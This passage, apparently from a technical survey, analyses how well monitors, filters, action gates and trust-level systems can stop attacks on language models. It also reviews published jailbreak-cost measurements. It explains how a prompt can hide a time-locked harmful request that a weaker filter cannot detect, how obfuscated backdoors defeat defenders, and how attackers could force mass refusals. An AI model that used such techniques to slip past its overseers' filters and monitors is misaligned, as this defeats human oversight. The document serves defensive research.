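Like the calibration bounds, this guarantee is too weak for rare harms. With *d* = 10 and a million examples in each set, ε is 2%, which permits 20,000 mistakes. Limiting mistakes to one in 10,000 would require about 74 billion examples in each set. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can do much better than the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Realistic monitors also have a much higher *d*. A linear classifier with 1,000 features has *d* = 1,001, which raises ε to 20% with a million examples.

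### Deciding one request at a time

Most services can't wait for a whole batch of inputs before responding. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of ordinary inputs into which an attacker can inject any number of others. The monitor labels each input or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Wrong labels and abstentions on ordinary inputs count as errors, but abstentions on injected inputs don't.

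If the monitor knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the total number of errors over *T* rounds is at most of order $d^2\log T$, however many inputs the attacker injects. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 errors for *d* = 10 and a million rounds. If the monitor could not abstain, an attacker could force errors indefinitely, even for a simple threshold rule.

If the monitor knows the distribution, it can estimate the penalty for abstaining. Several rules may fit all the labels so far but disagree about the next input. If a mistake would eliminate much of the remaining disagreement, the monitor makes a prediction and learns from the result. Otherwise it abstains.

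A developer only has samples of ordinary traffic, and an attacker may have contaminated them. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) drops the assumption that the monitor knows the distribution. For any α between 0 and 1/3, its algorithm makes at most about $T^{3\alpha}$ wrong predictions and $T^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions. With α = 1/4, both are of order $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, but the full limit on abstentions also includes the factor $d^2(\log T)^{5/3}$, which raises it above a million even for *d* = 1. The result therefore doesn't yet help a service of that size.

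A monitor that doesn't know the distribution faces an unavoidable trade-off between wrong predictions and wrongful abstentions. Yu and Blanchard construct a simple family of rules for which some attacker can force any monitor to make, on average over $T$ rounds, either $T^{\alpha}/32$ wrong predictions or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ wrongful abstentions, for any α between 0 and 1. With a million rounds and α = 1/2, that means an average of at least 31 wrong predictions or 500 wrongful abstentions.

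| Result | What the monitor must know or see | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Labelled training examples and the whole test batch | Sees the classifier and can replace any test example |
| Goel and colleagues | The distribution of ordinary inputs, and correct labels as it goes along | Adaptive |
| Yu and Blanchard | Correct labels as it goes along | Oblivious, or adaptive for some families of rules, such as linear classifiers |

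Whether a monitor can handle adaptive attackers for every family of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution is an open question.

In all three cases, the label depends only on the input, so none of these guarantees covers a request that is harmless from one user and harmful from another.

### Exact limits on an agent's actions

For agents, developers can often avoid judging text. Suppose an assistant may pay any one recipient at most $500 a day. A program called a gate blocks any payment that would take the recipient's total for the day above that limit. No prompt can get more than $500 to one recipient in a day, because the gate uses only the recipient, amount and date of each payment. An attacker could still make the assistant send $500 to each of 100 recipients, so the developer also needs a cap on the overall total.

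Ray works out which policies such a gate can enforce exactly, meaning that it lets no violation through and never interferes with an agent that complies. (Without the second condition, a gate could enforce any policy by blocking everything.) A policy must pass two tests:

- Every violation becomes definite at some particular action, so that the gate can block that action.
- The gate can calculate, from past actions and the proposed one, whether that point has come.

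A spending cap passes both tests, and so does a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation fails the first test, because the gate can't check whether a confirmation will follow when the agent proposes the payment. The gate can't undo a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment may interfere with an agent that would have complied.

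A third rule might forbid emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the list exactly, but recognising personal information usually takes a judge model that makes mistakes. The guarantee then depends on the judge's error rate and on how far an attacker can raise it, as with Ray's calibrated thresholds. The developer could instead block all email to people outside the list. A program can check this stricter rule exactly, but it would block many harmless emails.

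The guarantee for exact rules covers every sequence of proposed actions, including whatever the agent does after a block. This matters because blocking can change an agent's behaviour. In paired runs on 389 tasks, Ray found that a monitor based on a language model stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only when the monitor was running.

Developers can also write rules that are too complicated to check. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero. A developer might then deploy a safeguard that never blocks anything because of a mistake in the rules. Caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions need only counters that go up, and a program can always check rules of this kind, although this may take a long time.

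### Keeping untrusted text from giving orders

A spending cap limits the damage from an attack, but within the cap an attacker can still choose where the money goes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, published in July, describes a system that prevents untrusted text from starting an action at all. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it arrives through. From highest to lowest, the channels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. A monitor outside the language model applies five rules:

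- Information derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their trust levels.
- Only an authorisation from outside the text can raise a trust level.
- An action can go ahead only if the inputs that control it have enough trust.
- Stored information keeps its trust level, so text can't gain trust by passing through an intermediate step.
- The task comes from the most trusted instruction present.

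Suppose a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger. The language model may propose this, but the monitor blocks it because the instruction came from the web. Since there are only a few trust levels, Shkolnikov can check every combination and prove that untrusted text can't change the task or authorise an action. The proof holds even if someone has trained the language model to break the rules, but it assumes that the monitor, the person who assigns the channels and the software that carries out the actions are trustworthy.

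Untrusted text can still supply information for an authorised action. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, an attacker who controls the invoice can insert their own account number. A list of approved recipients would stop this, and a spending cap would limit the loss.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what the language model writes. Shkolnikov reduces the influence of untrusted text by having the model restate it as plain facts, without commands, before using it. In tests with Gemma 4 26B, restating the text and clearly labelling each source raised the share of attacks that failed to influence the answer from 27% to 94%, though the share was 87% against attackers who adapted. Limiting actions doesn't help when the text itself is the harm, as when a user wants instructions for a nerve agent.

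### Can an attacker force mass refusal?

All these methods refuse or block in uncertain cases, so an attacker might try to make the system useless for everyone else. With domain certification, one user's prompts don't affect other users' answers, because the guide and the threshold stay fixed. But an attacker who plants text in a web page that many users' assistants read could push those assistants off-topic, and the filter would then reject their answers.

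Consensus sampling gives a limit only if most of the models are safe. If the unsafe model in the three-model example assigns zero probability to both safe answers, the chance of abstaining after five rounds rises only from 5% to 7.7%. If the developer had cautiously set *s* = 1, so that the bound depends on the single safest model, the same zero probabilities would raise the chance of abstaining to 99.5%.

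The results on learning with abstention address the problem directly by limiting how many ordinary inputs the monitor rejects. With Rejectron, an attacker who replaces half the batch can get the replacements rejected, but at most a fraction ε of the original examples. Goel and colleagues limit wrongful abstentions to the order of $d^2\log T$, no matter how many inputs the attacker injects. But if a human reviews each abstention, the attacker can still overwhelm the reviewers, because neither result limits how many injected inputs the monitor sends them.

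An attacker can also use up an exact cap to block legitimate actions. If a company's agents share a daily limit of $10,000, an attacker who tricks one agent into making $10,000 of permitted payments stops all the others from paying until the next day. A separate limit for each account would confine the disruption to accounts that the attacker controls or whose agents they have tricked.

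## Attackers with limited computing power and money

Many of the earlier proofs allow the attacker unlimited computing power. No real attacker has that, and cryptographers get useful guarantees by assuming a limit. Anyone with unlimited time could break most ciphers by trying every key, but these ciphers are secure in practice because the search would take far too long. A developer might hope for a similar proof that finding a working jailbreak would take more computing power or money than any attacker has.

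No one has proved such a guarantee for a language model, and experience so far is discouraging. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had been reported to stop almost all attacks in weaker tests.

The defender's computing power is also limited. A monitor has to check every prompt, so developers usually design it to use much less computation than the model it protects, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

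### Requests that a weaker filter can't recognise

Suppose *G* is a source of innocent prompts and *G′* is a source of prompts that contain hidden harmful requests. The two are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient filter *F*, the difference

$$\Big|\Pr_{x\sim G}[F\text{ accepts }x]-\Pr_{x\sim G'}[F\text{ accepts }x]\Big|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the length *n* of the secret values grows. A filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts then accepts almost exactly 99% of the harmful ones too. A program with unlimited time might still separate the two perfectly.

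Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for any prompt source *G* with enough variety, there are a language model *M′* and a second source *G′*, about as fast as *G*, whose prompts can make *M′* produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than *M′* can tell these prompts from those of *G*.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, ending at 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With numbers hundreds of digits long,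 there is no known way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, and anyone without them has to do the squarings one after another. If the filter can do 10 million squarings per prompt and the model can do a billion, the attacker can use just a few thousand multiplications to make a puzzle that takes 500 million squarings to solve.

The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to the puzzle as the key. With some extra processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
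2. The attacker writes a prompt the way *G* would, but uses these bits wherever *G* would make a random choice. If *G* picks "big" or "large" with equal probability, for example, a 0 gives "big" and a 1 gives "large".
3. The model *M′* recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The filter can also recover the bits, but it can't solve the puzzle in the time it has, and without the answer the bits look like an innocent writer's random choices. The prompts must vary enough to hold the message, and a form that accepts only 1,000 different inputs could carry about ten bits.

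The attacker in this proof needs very little computing power, so the filter would still fail if the guarantee covered only attackers with modest computers. The attacker is protected by the same hardness assumption that normally protects people who use ciphers.

### Some models, not all models

The theorem establishes that there is a model for which every fast filter fails. This isn't true of every model, since a model that refuses everything needs no filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived, because someone has to build it to look for hidden puzzles. A user could instead ask an ordinary model to decode a message and follow it, but the filter could then block the visible request to decode.

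Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, which goes further than the theorem. They point out that flaws that seemed artificial at first have later caused real damage, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. This is a reason for caution, but not evidence that current models behave like *M′*.

The theorem means that a certifier can't argue that a low-compute prompt filter works regardless of the model it protects, and needs evidence about the particular model. A simpler version of the problem already occurs in practice when an attacker encodes a request in a cipher that the large model can decode but the small filter can't.

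The theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in building one, because a trusted filter that capable could replace the model. But a developer might be willing to use the extra computing power for a few high-risk subjects. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity might also detect the request after the model has decrypted it.

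Another option is to filter the model's outputs. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model, there are a second model of about the same speed and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, however, an output counts as harmful because of a message hidden in a puzzle. A business plan whose damage appears only when someone carries it out might be similar, but instructions for a nerve agent are not. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

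Rewriting each prompt before the model reads it may not help either. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in text) can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden request can survive them too.

### Backdoors as a game

If the attacker and the model share a secret key, Ball and colleagues need only a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist, and the result then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time. A model with such a key has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how well a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger when it arrives, in this game:

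1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from a known family. The function answers yes or no to each input.
2. A referee draws a trigger at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function *f\** from the same family. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and has to say which it is.

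The trigger must be random, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and no defender could tell them apart.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can keep the chance of losing to order *d*ε, where *d* is the VC dimension of the family and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs usually misses it, so the new function probably doesn't have it. The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote. With the constants in the proof, the chance of losing is at most about 15*d*ε, which is 1.5% for *d* = 1,000 and ε = one in a million.

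The learning step can take exponential time, and for some families no efficient method can replace it. Suppose the family contains all programs up to a certain size, and the backdoor changes the answer to a single input. For programs of a million bits with 100-bit inputs, the unlimited defender loses less than once in 10^22 games. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, as the inputs get longer, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip. They assume that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled efficiently. If two programs behave identically, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The attacker hides the altered answer by scrambling both the original function and the backdoored one.

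Other families are easy to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose the inputs are random bits, the trees have 1,000 branches and ε is one in a billion. For a backdoor to be that rare, the trigger must pass through at least 15 tests in the original tree or the altered one. Each branch that long has a probability of at most 1/2^15, and there are at most 1,000 of them, so a random input goes that deep at most about 3% of the time. A defender who flags inputs that reach a depth of 15 therefore errs at most about 3% of the time, and runs the tree only once.

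Ball and colleagues argue that safety requires access to a model's internals. Christiano and colleagues show that complete access helps with decision trees but isn't always enough. Whether it helps with trained neural networks is unknown. Both results concern attackers who can build or alter the model, so neither shows whether an efficient filter exists against a user who can only write prompts.

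### The price of a jailbreak

Even without a proof that attackers can't find a jailbreak, testers can measure how much it costs to find one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for FAR.AI in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into over 100 million jailbreaks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

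The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they repeated the check on 24 others, and they used the full set only if it passed again.

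| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result when it describes the $58 attack on this model as working in every area tested.

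The estimated cost also depends on how it is measured. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, the average cost was $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would spend $206 to find and confirm a single reliable jailbreak, giving near-duplicates less weight than distinct jailbreaks.

### What it means that a model held

The $14,000 figure is calculated in the same way as the bound for random prompts that all fail. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that work is probably at most 0.3%, so an attacker who draws from the same pool should expect to need at least 330 tries. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. But this is a lower bound on the average cost. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker who spends only $1,420 still has nearly a 10% chance of success.

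The report gives the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the search also found nothing. The figure therefore can't be used to rank the cases in which models resisted attack, and it mainly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did.

The biology results may also look better than they should. The automated judges missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks that human reviewers identified. If the misses were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fail the 75% criterion. The misses can't have been spread entirely evenly, because ten jailbreaks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that missed successes don't affect the ranking of models, which is plausible given the size of the gaps between models. However, the misses make a result of zero less reassuring.

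The tests also left out attacks that repeatedly change a prompt in response to the target's replies. These may be the most relevant attacks against the models that withstood the tests. In June, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

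### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but every system tested was still vulnerable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the red team, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours for models six months apart.

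The protection varies by type of harm. For one model, Davies reported about 5 hours for requests related to biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the gains to developers' effort rather than to more capable models, and found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks.

More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This was probably GPT-5.5, which was still OpenAI's latest public model at the end of June. Yet FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw in the meantime, or the red team's jailbreak may not have met FAR.AI's criterion. Still, a skilled person may be able to jailbreak a model in a working day even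 if it withstands a large automated search, and six hours of expert time costs $1,200 at $200 an hour.

The hours an attack takes also depend on what the testers can see. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that government red teams could directly see the scores from its safety classifiers, which let them refine their attacks. An outsider without the scores would probably need longer.

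In tests with adaptive attackers, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help on any of them. This is more informative than an average over attempts when an attacker can try repeatedly. The test leaves out the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production, so it may overstate the risk from the full system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can make the newer model look safer than it is. For the system card's fixed tests, for example, attacking programs wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models.

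### Public break rates and rankings

Break rates measure how often attacks succeed, not how much they cost. On Gray Swan's test for help with biological weapons, a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time, about twice the model's rate for chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 6.2% for biological and 5.7% for chemical weapons.

Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026. Participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded on 2.8% of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have made only a few attempts, but skill probably explains much of the difference. The average rate is therefore a poor measure of what the best attackers can do.

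On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of common jailbreak techniques. The index leaves more sophisticated attacks for later versions. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

A score that combines a model's refusals of harmful requests with its answers to harmless ones can hide large differences in security. If the score is an arithmetic mean in which refusals count double, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 88.7, and so does a model that refuses 88% and answers 90%. The second model lets through six times as many harmful requests. A certifier should ask for the refusal rate separately.

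Neither a break rate nor a price shows how much harm a jailbreak can do. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks based on how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The rating for the same behaviour can change over time. Finding the Log4Shell software flaw would have been a serious capability in December 2021, when it was unknown, but would give an attacker nothing new now that every scanner detects it.

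### Why the true price may be lower

Once someone has found a jailbreak, the computing power and money they spent are an upper bound on what an attacker with the same tools and access needs. A failed search gives no lower bound, because another method might find a jailbreak immediately.

For the same model and jailbreaks, an attacker's costs depend heavily on the search method. By Timm and colleagues' figures, finding a reliable cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost about $6,200 if the attacker fully tested every random combination, but $581 if they first tried each combination on eight requests.

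The bound applies only to attackers who can do what the testers did. FAR.AI's prices are based on using its own toolkit and exclude the cost of building it. Someone starting from nothing might pay much more, while someone who already has a working jailbreak pays nothing for the search. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Buyers can also share the cost of a search, so a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find would cost 1,000 buyers $14 each.

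Better AI tools can lower the price of an attack even if the target model never changes. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which had previously taken experts hours. If the cost of a search halved every six months, a price of $14,000 would fall to $3,500 in a year. A certified price therefore needs a date and a description of the tools used.

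### Query limits, bans and patches

A developer can make jailbreaks more expensive to find by banning accounts, and slower to find by limiting prompts. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents and works 0.1% of the time, so finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 attempts and $50 on average. If 5% of failed attempts lead to a ban and a new account costs $20, replacing banned accounts adds about $1,000. Limiting each account to 100 prompts a day would also stretch the search to ten days, unless the attacker uses several accounts at once.

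These measures do little against an attacker who develops the jailbreak on a different model and tries it on the target only at the end. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors those accounts across conversations, which could make each further attempt less likely to work.

Patching limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. If an attacker needs 20 days on average to find a new jailbreak and the developer closes each one after five days of use, the attacker has a working jailbreak 20% of the time. If better tools cut the search to five days, that share rises to 50%. The effects of patches and better training seem to accumulate. Hall found that the number of known jailbreaks that still worked fell from 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, although the last test ended early and may have missed some.

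A developer can't fix a jailbreak before learning of it, so an attacker who uses one quietly may keep it for months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix the jailbreaks they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a public programme. Such reports still need checking, as in a case described by Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek. Anthropic rejected a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 because some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information.
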